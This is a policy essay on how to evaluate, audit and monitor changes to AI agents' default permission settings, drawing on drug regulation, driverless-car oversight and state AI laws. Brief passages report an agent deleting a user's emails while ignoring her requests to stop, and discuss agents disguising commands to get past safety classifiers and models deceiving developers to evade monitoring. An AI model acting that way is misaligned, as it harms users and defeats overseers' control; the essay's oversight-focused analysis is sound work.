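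Even if the 97% agreement rate is accurate, it leaves about 22 questionable renewals per 1,000 requests (3% of 720). Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the drug. The list includes vitamin E, but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, so a single agreement rate combines very different risks. Whether it is acceptable also depends on how often physicians make such mistakes when renewing prescriptions themselves, which the pilot can't measure because it has no comparison group.

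The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. At that point a licensed practitioner had to authorize every request, so the record reflects the AI and the practitioner working together. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) also cited the practitioner's review when the state's medical board called for the pilot's suspension. That is a fair defense of the first phase, but it isn't evidence about later phases, in which patients could take the drug before anyone has checked the decision.

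A developer could adapt the phases to an inbox agent. Review after the fact would suit archiving, which the user can reverse the next day. It would come too late for permanent deletion, so the developer would have to delay the deletion or keep the approval prompt.

Doctronic can also "tune the system" to approve more renewals, as one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare. If it does, the agreement rate measured before the change will no longer apply to the system patients use.

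### Rules for promotion and demotion

Some researchers want agents to earn autonomy according to fixed rules. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, would apply such rules to each skill separately, so an inbox agent might archive mail without asking but still ask before sending a reply. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, would tie an agent's authority to evidence that still fits current conditions. The table compares these proposals with the plan for disaster mapping and with Utah's pilot.

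| Rule | How the agent gains autonomy | How it loses autonomy | What has been tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Corrections fall below their earlier rate and a set limit, and a person authorizes the change | Automatically, if corrections rise too far or the work becomes too unfamiliar | The quality of outputs on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, but not the promotion rule |
| Angelidis and colleagues | It passes a benchmark, a replay, shadow running and supervised use, in that order | It drops a step after a failure | A review of existing benchmarks, but not the sequence itself |
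| Shajari | New evidence supports more authority, up to a ceiling that the user sets | Automatically, when the evidence no longer applies | Loss and recovery of authority in simulated trading |
| Utah's pilot | The system completes a set number of patients | The state can end the agreement at any time | The first phase, with real patients |

Weber and Taneja give the most precise rule. They divide an agent's work into windows of equal size and calculate the share of outputs that a person corrected in each. The agent earns promotion only if this share is lower than it was three windows earlier and below a fixed limit. If a reliable quality score exists, enough outputs must also pass it.

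The comparison with an earlier window is weak evidence of improvement, so the test depends more on the fixed limit. If a person corrects 5% of outputs on average and each window has 100 outputs, an agent that has not improved will still have fewer corrections in the later window about 43% of the time by chance. An agent that needed no corrections in either window would fail the comparison, because its count could not fall.

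Corrections also fall when the reviewer stops reading carefully, a bigger problem that Weber and Taneja acknowledge. Suppose an agent consistently makes eight mistakes per 100 outputs. If the reviewer catches all eight at first but only three later, the agent's error rate appears to have fallen by more than half. They recommend planting occasional errors to check on the reviewer. If the reviewer catches 15 of 40 planted errors, or 37.5%, then three corrections suggest about eight real mistakes (3 / 0.375). The developer could base promotion on this adjusted estimate, as long as the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

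Shajari addresses a different weakness: evidence can become outdated even if the agent doesn't change. A trading agent that earned its authority in calm markets would lose some of it in a crash. The system would reject any order still in the queue and require a new authorization. An inbox agent that holds replies for ten minutes before sending them could use the same check. Shajari's scripted tests show that the software withdraws and restores authority as designed, at least with a simulated broker, but they don't measure whether this prevents harm.

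A developer could test any of these rules the same way it tests the default. Whenever an agent qualified to perform a skill alone, the developer would promote it for a random half of users and keep the approval prompt for the others. If users with the promoted agent suffered clearly more harm, the rule would be promoting agents too early.

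## Who should produce and judge the evidence

How independent an evaluation is depends on who pays, who designs the test, who holds the raw data, who grades the outcomes, who may publish, and who decides what happens next. Developers often call an evaluation independent because an outside organization took part, but that organization might have designed the test without ever seeing the raw results, or graded the results without having the right to publish them.

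| | FDA-ordered inhaler trials | Waymo's crash study | In-house software experiment | Commissioned AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Manufacturers | Waymo | The software firm | The AI developer |
| Who designs the test | Manufacturers, to meet FDA requirements | Waymo | The firm | The evaluator, within a scope the developer can influence |
| Who holds the raw data | Manufacturers and the FDA | Waymo, though its crash reports are public | The firm | Depends on the contract |
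| Who grades outcomes | An outside committee | Waymo, from federally required reports | The firm's own software | Usually the evaluator |
| Who may publish | Manufacturers and the FDA | Anyone who uses the public data | The firm | Depends on the contract |
| Who decides | The FDA | California for permits, Waymo for software updates | The firm | The developer |

The company pays in all four cases. The inhaler trials are still the most independent, because outsiders graded the outcomes and the FDA made the decision.

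Two answers in the last column depend on contracts that the public rarely sees. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. In the tests of Claude Code's auto mode, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs prepared the attacks, but Anthropic decided whether to change the default.

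### How sponsorship affects results

The best evidence that funding matters comes from medicine, where researchers sort trials of similar treatments by who paid for them and compare the results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that a 2017 review by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, combined 75 of these studies. Together, the studies compared more than 8,000 trials.

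The Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored studies reported favorable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reported favorable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of industry-sponsored studies did.

The evidence about harms is weaker, which matters because the main claim about a wider default is that it causes no more harm than a narrower one. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes an earlier version of the review, which found that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms. In the 2017 version, the comparison of harms used only four papers, and its confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show whether sponsorship makes a treatment look safer.

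The review also cannot show that sponsorship caused the whole difference in efficacy. Companies may pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. But they may also choose a weak comparator or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on standard checks such as randomization, and better on blinding, so an auditor who checked only whether a study followed good procedures could miss the choices that made its result favorable. Likewise, a developer could run a flawless study comparing its classifier with a distracted approver and learn nothing about attentive users.

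Sharing the cost of a study with another funder may slightly reduce bias toward the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92.1% of the 303 trials that industry funded alone and 80.1% of the 106 with mixed funding. These trials were unusually influential, so the percentages may not apply to others.

The same study found no clear link between openness about methods and results that favored the sponsor. Results were favorable in 89.7% of trials with a publicly available protocol and 84.0% of those without one, a gap that chance could explain. Outsiders could usually read the protocol, but data were available for only five of the 409 trials, so they could not easily repeat the analysis.

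### What the FDA gains from individual records

Including academic authors in a trial does not guarantee that its data are handled independently. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data without help from the sponsor or a research contractor in only one of them.

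The FDA depends less on a company's summary because it usually receives patient-level data, which record what happened to each participant. Reviewers can apply a different definition of an outcome, look for implausible entries and find out who dropped out. In Opill's ACCESS study, these kinds of checks led FDA reviewers to estimate a higher pregnancy rate than the company had. The FDA can also send inspectors to clinics to compare the data with the original medical records.

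For an agent, the equivalent would be a file with one row per session. Each row would record the assigned default, the mode the person used, the versions of the model and classifier, the agent's actions and the graded outcome. A file like this for Anthropic's study of flagged sessions would let outsiders calculate how common harm was among all sessions.

An outside outcome committee guards against biased judgments, which can occur even when the data are complete. Suppose that the prompt group and the classifier group each have 40 clear harms and 40 borderline cases. A grader who hopes to release the classifier counts half of the borderline cases as harms in the prompt group but only a quarter in the classifier group. The totals are 60 and 50, so the classifier appears to cut harm by 17% even though it made no difference. A committee that does not know which default applied to each case cannot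 favor one in this way, although it may still make mistakes.

Individual records also let a regulator have the outcomes graded again. In 2010, an FDA reviewer read case files from RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in which patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug. The reviewer argued that the investigators had handled some cases in ways that favored the drug. The FDA required a new review of the outcomes, and the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried it out. Duke's results were close to the original ones, and in 2013 the FDA loosened its restrictions on the drug. The second grading helped the company because the favorable result no longer depended on the judgment of people who knew which patients were taking the drug.

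### What Cruise showed California

On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Bloomberg News reported that the Cruise car braked hard but ran over the pedestrian. It then tried to pull over, driving another 20 feet at up to 7 mph with the pedestrian underneath.

Cruise met the California DMV the next day. The California DMV (2023) states in its suspension order that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The department learned about the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage on October 13.

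The department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on October 24 (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). It cited, among other grounds, a rule against misrepresenting safety information. Cruise disputed this and told CalMatters (2023) that it had played the complete video several times at the meeting. The California Highway Patrol supported the DMV's account.

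Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, offered a partial explanation in January 2024. It concluded that employees had tried to play the full video for regulators, but a poor internet connection had probably kept the regulators from seeing it clearly. The employees had not mentioned the dragging because they expected the video to show it.

In 2024, Cruise paid penalties of $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency over its incomplete disclosures. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. These sums were small for a company of Cruise's size, and losing its permits hurt the business far more.

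The DMV depended on Cruise to find out about the second movement, whether Cruise hid it or described it badly. The crash had also injured someone and brought in several agencies, one of which could correct the record. By contrast, an agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong address may leave no evidence outside the developer's logs and the recipient's inbox. If the developer's report ends with the agent's completion message, a regulator could miss the harm. Regulators therefore need a right to retrieve the full logs themselves, and developers need to store those logs where the product team cannot alter them.

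### Certificates and audits for AI

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest of their autonomy levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew it if the agent's specifications or environment changed, for example if the agent gained a tool that could edit a database.

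Feng and colleagues suggest identifying the right level by giving the agent a set of tasks with no human help, then adding help in each round until it reaches a required success rate. The test measures how much human involvement the agent needs to finish its work, but not how much damage it does in the process. An inbox agent could pass every task alone and still delete a few messages its owner wanted. A certificate would specify the user's role, but a safety study would still have to show whether that role was safe.

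Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to confidential information. The audits would cover unintended behavior that harms users or their property, as well as misuse, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that could rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI and the next one up as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. Some of the paper's many coauthors work for organizations that assess or insure AI systems, so they have a professional interest in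 demand for audits, although they also call for a public body to hold auditors to account.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business made a less detailed promise to the US government when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and oversight by an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

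In December, the companies agreed to hire the outside auditor by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

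Anthropic has promised outsiders more access than the accord requires. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. One measure they would monitor is how well people oversee AI agents on Anthropic's own systems, rather than on customers' systems.

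Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory. From 2028, companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law and describe any deviations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. A company that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

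The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that first passed the state Senate also barred the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and barred the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. It gave the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but let the developer restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises.

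### Whether an ordinary change of default would trigger a review

None of these arrangements clearly covers a developer changing the default permission setting for new users. The table shows how each would have applied to Claude Code's new default.

| Arrangement | What prompts a review | Would it have covered the new default? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate | A change to the agent's specifications or environment | Probably not, unless the certificate covered default settings |
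| Audits that Brundage and colleagues propose | A regular schedule and major changes, such as new releases | Only if auditors counted the default as a major change |
| White House accord | The company's hiring of an auditor to assess its controls | Only if those controls included default settings |
| Illinois audit | The calendar, once a year from 2028 | Probably not |

Certificates seem like the best fit, but they have a loophole. A certificate states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Claude Code already let users turn off approvals altogether, so its certificate would have had to allow a high level before August 2026, and changing the default would not have exceeded it. Certificates could close this loophole by stating both the highest level available and the default level.

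The Illinois law is a poor fit. It concerns catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A default that lost the mail of 10,000 people in separate incidents would fall far short of that threshold. The law also requires a new risk report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, but a developer can replace permission prompts with a classifier without changing the agent's model.

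The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so many agents may use models it doesn't cover. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer. Training compute is a bad way to decide which defaults need a review, because a smaller model with broad autonomy by default can be more dangerous than a larger one that asks before it acts.

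An auditor in Illinois could still examine a default if the developer's safety framework mentioned it, because the law requires developers to follow their frameworks. Companies can therefore volunteer their defaults for audit by including them in the framework, but the prospect of an audit also gives them a reason to leave defaults out.

Federal policy also focuses on models. An executive order described in Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) lets companies voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model for 30 days before release, mainly so officials can look for cybersecurity threats. A later change to what an agent built on that model is allowed to do would not start another 30-day period. California's rules for driverless cars are a better precedent because a company must apply to modify its permit when it changes the level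 of automation.

### Cost, delay and auditors who want to be rehired

Outside review costs money, but reviewers do not have to read every session. Suppose a study produces 600 suspected harms, and outside graders read all of them along with 2,000 randomly chosen sessions. At ten minutes each, this takes about 430 hours, or 11 weeks of work for one person. A large developer can easily afford that, but a small one might not be able to. A rule could therefore exempt small firms when the possible harm is minor, but not when it is irreversible, because such harm is no less serious when a small company causes it.

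Delay is a stronger objection to outside evaluation, because developers sometimes need to fix a classifier within hours of an attack. An outside evaluator can prepare by keeping a set of dangerous actions that the developer has never seen and testing each new version on it. The developer could also register one protocol that covers a series of updates. Changes that only make the classifier stricter could take effect immediately and go through review later.

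A held-out test becomes less informative each time the developer learns the score. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a classifier, each of which misses 10% of dangerous actions, to the same 200 hidden cases. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best will appear to miss only about 6%, by chance. The evaluator should therefore limit the number of attempts, report all of them and keep replacing old cases with new ones.

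There may also be too few qualified auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". This is a serious problem for audits of catastrophic risk, which need people who understand the most advanced models. Judging a default is partly more familiar work, since statisticians know how to check a noninferiority study and human factors researchers know how to test whether people notice a warning. They would need help from security specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia when no single organization has all the skills needed.

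Developers have good reason to keep some information secret. An attacker could defeat a classifier more easily after reading its exact instructions. But publishing how many sessions ran in each mode, how many were flagged and how many involved serious harm would reveal very little about how the classifier works. Session logs are more sensitive because they contain users' private messages and code. Graders could read them inside the developer's secure systems, with users' consent, and outsiders could receive a version without the text.

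The most difficult problem is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing a default that is not safe enough. A developer that quietly hires five evaluators then has a 67% chance of getting at least one favorable report, even if all five are honest. If each evaluation were registered before it started, the public could see that the other four reports were missing.

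A registered auditor would still want to be hired again next year. The Illinois bill forbids payment that depends on the result, but a developer could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for favorable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want research into other ways of paying auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that a public body uses to assign auditors.

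Outside evaluators can also do poor work. One with little access may use unrealistic tests, and one with a reputation for finding problems may exaggerate them. Sharing the data protects against both, because it lets the developer and other researchers check the evaluator's conclusions.

### More independence for more serious harm

The requirements for outside review should depend on the worst harm that could plausibly follow from an action and on whether anyone could undo it. Requiring a regulator's approval before an agent may archive newsletters would waste time, but a developer should not decide alone that an agent may make irreversible changes to hospital records.

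| Worst plausible harm | Example | Who should produce and judge the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to undo | Archiving the wrong newsletter | The developer runs and grades its own experiment, publishes the totals and decides. |
| Serious but recoverable | Deleting important mail that stays in the trash for 30 days | The developer registers its plan publicly. Graders from outside the product team work without knowing the default, and outside researchers can analyze the session data. The developer decides. |
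| Serious and irreversible | Sending a confidential file to a stranger | An outside evaluator also designs hidden tests, holds a copy of the data and may publish without permission. A panel independent of the product team must approve the change. |
| Irreversible harm to many people | Altering treatment records across a hospital | A regulator also approves the change and can retrieve the full logs directly. |

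The developer should not be the only one to decide which row applies, since it could avoid an outside review by calling an irreversible action minor. An outside evaluator could decide this once for each type of action, such as deleting, sending or paying. Defaults within one product can then follow different rules. An inbox agent might start archiving by itself after an in-house experiment, but keep asking before it sends attachments until the outside review is complete.

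This arrangement also rewards developers for making mistakes reversible. If an agent moves mail to a trash folder instead of permanently deleting it, the action needs less outside review and users are safer. The developer would first have to show that people notice the missing mail before the 30-day recovery period ends.

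## Monitoring after the change and grounds for reversing it

A study finished before a default changes describes only the agent, users and tasks of that time. To learn whether harm has risen since, a developer needs a signal of harm and a count of exposure, such as sessions or miles, because ten harms in a month could be a good result or a terrible one depending on the number of sessions. The developer also needs someone with the power to reverse the change and a threshold for action. The threshold should be fixed beforehand, because without one a developer with a popular product can always find a reason to wait for more data.

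| | Harm signal | Exposure | Threshold | Who can reverse the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary drug reports | Side effects that someone suspects and reports | None | None | The FDA |
| Sentinel, the FDA's active system | Diagnoses in insurance and medical records | Patients taking the drug, and for how long | Investigators can set one for each analysis | The FDA |
| Driverless cars in California | Crashes, malfunctions and police notices | Miles driven | "Unreasonable risk" or "imminent hazard", with no number | The state DMV |
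| Claude Code's auto mode | Flagged sessions, complaints and blocked actions | Sessions, which Anthropic can count | None in the announcement | Anthropic, or a customer's administrator |

### Voluntary reports and active surveillance

Doctors and patients in the US can report suspected side effects to the FDA, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. These reports can reveal a reaction that no trial was looking for. But they are a poor measure of how common a reaction is, because many people never report and nobody records how many patients took the drug without a reaction. If doctors report 5% of a drug's serious side effects and news coverage raises this to 10%, the number of reports doubles even though patients are no worse off.

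Something similar seems to have happened with dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the older alternative. The agency investigated with a pilot version of Sentinel, a surveillance system built after Congress ordered active monitoring of drugs in 2007. Insurers and health systems keep their records on their own computers, run a program that the FDA sends them, and return the totals. Since the records show who filled a prescription and when, investigators can calculate a bleeding rate for each drug.

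The pilot analysis found that serious bleeding was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common among new users of warfarin as among new users of dabigatran. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had little reason to report it. The pilot had correctly dismissed the worst fear about dabigatran, but a larger FDA study in 2014 found a problem it had missed. Among more than 134,000 Medicare patients, those taking dabigatran had about a third as much bleeding in the brain as those taking warfarin, but 28% more major bleeding in the stomach and intestines.

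When access to a drug widens to nonprescription sale, investigators using Sentinel also lose track of many of the people taking it, because insurance records generally don't show what people buy without a prescription. Similarly, an agent developer who removes permission prompts can no longer count how often users refuse.

### California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving

Companies that operate driverless cars must report crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the most serious within five days. These reports leave out dangerous driving that happens not to cause a crash.

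In the fall of 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites company documents that list eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury, so a regulator who looked only at crashes would have missed them.

California's DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit on November 11. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working. Three cars had entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had appeared to try to bypass a highway patrol traffic break.

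The DMV did not publish a rate of incidents per freeway mile or compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, who also sometimes enter closed lanes. The incidents therefore don't show that the cars were worse than people at avoiding construction zones. But the department had good reason not to wait for that comparison, because an earlier correction had failed. Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had paused freeway rides in May over the same problem. It filed a federal recall in June that described more than a dozen incursions, and resumed freeway service later in the year.

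The ban covered only freeways, so Waymo's rides on city streets continued. This scope matched the evidence well. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes was measured off the freeways, so it supported leaving the city service running but gave the DMV little evidence about closed freeway lanes. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority.

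The freeway ban was still in force on November 30. Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars but had no final remedy, so it had temporarily removed their ability to use freeways. KQED reports that the restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, and Potter notes that the department has given no timeline.

A separate investigation shows why the DMV should want evidence gathered after the repair. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

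California can also respond to problems smaller than a pattern of incursions. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and Inside Global Tech explains that the company must respond within 72 hours. Local officials can also declare an emergency area that cars must avoid, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out. An agent developer could build similarly narrow switches, such as one that turns off permanent deletion for every inbox agent within minutes but doesn't affect archiving.

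### What an agent's developer can see

A developer can see a great deal of what happens in its own products. Anthropic, for example, can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, including each tool call, block and interruption. But it is difficult to tell which of these events involved harm.

A fall in blocked actions could mean that the agent has improved or that the classifier has become worse at spotting danger. Interruptions are also a weak signal. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in mainly to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users can complain only about harm they notice.

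Safety systems that flag suspicious sessions come closer to measuring harm. But if hospitals and banks are less likely than hobbyists to let Anthropic use their data, its analysis of flagged sessions will miss much of the most sensitive work.

A developer sees less when another company builds an agent on its model. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests to its API into one session, so it may see a command to delete a customer's record without knowing what led to it. It also can't see whether a person at the other company reviewed the action afterwards, and it may not know whether a financial trade that Claude ordered took place. The company that runs the agent has this information, so it has to do part of the monitoring.

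Privacy protections can hide rare harms. Anthropic's analysis of API traffic groups similar actions and automatically drops groups that come from too few customers or tool calls. Although this keeps analysts from identifying anyone, it would also hide a new kind of failure that has affected only three customers. Such a system is useful for studying common behavior, but to find rare disasters, a developer also needs a way for users to agree to share a particular session after something goes wrong.

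Outsiders can learn something about AI use without reading private conversations. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three research institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage. The raw conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers, and the researchers received only aggregated results, which they could publish even if they were inconvenient for the company. The FDA's Sentinel system also sends queries to where the data is held. But Sentinel combines records from many organizations, and the FDA can have investigators check recorded diagnoses against a sample of medical charts. A similar system for agents would need several developers to use the same definition of a serious harm, and graders who could check some of the sessions behind the totals.

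A developer can also test the live classifier by sending it known dangerous actions, say 200 a day, without running them. If the classifier normally blocks 89%, it should stop about 178. A day with only 160 blocked would be very unlikely to result from chance, so the developer could investigate a faulty update before many users had lost anything. This test can't detect an agent that has begun to propose more dangerous actions, so the developer still has to count real harms.

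### What state law requires developers to report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require AI developers to report a "critical safety incident". SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the RAISE Act's effective date as January 1, 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
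| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who oversees reporting | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The New York deadline is much shorter, but for most agent failures neither deadline would matter. The text of the California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

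- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

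An encyclopedia entry on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the same four categories in the New York law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states define catastrophic risk identically. As in Illinois, the definition involves a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

OpenClaw arguably escaped its user's control when it deleted hundreds of Summer Yue's emails and ignored her messages telling it to stop. But nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so a developer would not have to report a similar failure. A developer also would not have to report an agent that wipes a small company's database or sends a client's tax return to a stranger.

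It is less clear whether a developer would have to report a hospital agent that altered a treatment record. If one patient were injured, the incident might count as a loss of control, a term that SB 53 doesn't define. An agent that disguised a command to get it past a classifier might fall under the deception category, but only if this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. In both cases, the agent would also have to run on a model above the computing threshold, which is the same in California and Illinois.

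These laws address catastrophes, so they reasonably leave out smaller harms such as lost email. Requiring a report within 72 hours of every unwanted deletion would overwhelm the states with paperwork. Monitoring a default requires a different rule, under which developers regularly report the number of serious harms and the number of sessions for each type of action.

The reports would also have to reach people who could use them. California exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that combines incidents and omits names, but another developer whose classifier has the same weakness might need the details within days.

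### An alarm for rising harm

Once nearly everyone has the new default, few users remain on the old one for comparison. The developer can instead compare the rate of harm with a fixed figure from the earlier study.

Suppose the study found one serious harm per 10,000 sessions, and the developer wants to know if the rate has doubled. After n sessions with x harms, it can calculate this score:

score = x ln 2 − n/10,000

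The formula compares how well two rates, one and two harms per 10,000 sessions, fit the data. If harms occur independently at a steady rate, the number in n sessions follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of seeing exactly x harms at the higher rate is then 2ˣe^(−n/10,000) times the probability at the lower rate. The score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, so each harm adds about 0.69 and every 10,000 sessions subtract 1.

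The alarm sounds when the score exceeds 2.89, which is ln(0.90/0.05). The 0.90 is the chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, and the 0.05 is the chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed. These probabilities are approximate and apply to a test that also stops when the score falls below −2.25, or ln(0.10/0.95). At that point the developer concludes that the rate has not doubled and starts a new round with the score at zero.

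| Sessions in the round | Harms expected at the old rate | Harms expected at double the rate | Harms needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| 200,000 | 20 | 40 | 34 |

After 100,000 sessions, 18 harms give a score of 2.48, which does not trigger the alarm, but 19 give a score of 3.17, which does. The developer can check this score after every session, as with the score for staged releases.

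The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to each round. When the rate of harm hasn't changed, a round lasts about 65,000 sessions on average. A product with 10,000 sessions a day would therefore go through about 56 rounds a year and have two or three false alarms. Reducing this risk to 1% would raise the threshold to 4.50, so an alarm at 100,000 sessions would take 21 harms instead of 19. For irreversible harms, a developer should probably accept the extra false alarms if its first response is a narrow restriction and an investigation.

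Undetected harms are a more serious problem. Suppose the true rate has doubled, but users now notice only half of the harms because they no longer see each action. After 100,000 sessions there have been 20 harms, and the developer knows about 10. The score is −3.07, low enough that the developer would already have concluded from the test that nothing was wrong. Delays have the same effect, because new sessions lower the score immediately but their harms may take weeks to be discovered. If people usually find a missing message within 30 days, the developer should leave out sessions less than 30 days old. For faster warning, it can set a separate alarm for early signs of harm, such as messages restored from the trash.

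Harm can also double in one type of session while the average barely changes. If sessions that touch live databases account for 5% of all harm, doubling their harm raises the total by only 5%. The developer therefore needs separate alarms for the most dangerous types of action, just as California needed to look at freeways separately from city streets. But if each of ten independent alarms has a 5% chance of a false alarm per round, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 40%.

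### When the evidence expires

A new model can propose more dangerous actions than the old one, or disguise them in ways the classifier hasn't encountered. New tools allow harms that earlier studies could not have measured. New users may do different work and understand less about what the agent can do.

How people use an agent can also change without a new release from the developer. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February. A study from fall 2025 would have described shorter tasks and mostly different people.

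Some results stay valid longer than others. Anthropic's finding that testers approved most dangerous commands concerns how people read prompts, so replacing the classifier doesn't affect it. The 89% block rate applies to one version of the classifier and could be out of date within a day. For each piece of evidence, the developer should therefore specify what changes would invalidate it and set a date after which the developer must recheck it even if nothing seems to have changed.

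### Deciding which updates need a new study

If every small update required a new study, a developer would either stop improving its classifier or ignore the rule. The FDA avoids this problem for AI medical devices, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, by letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024.

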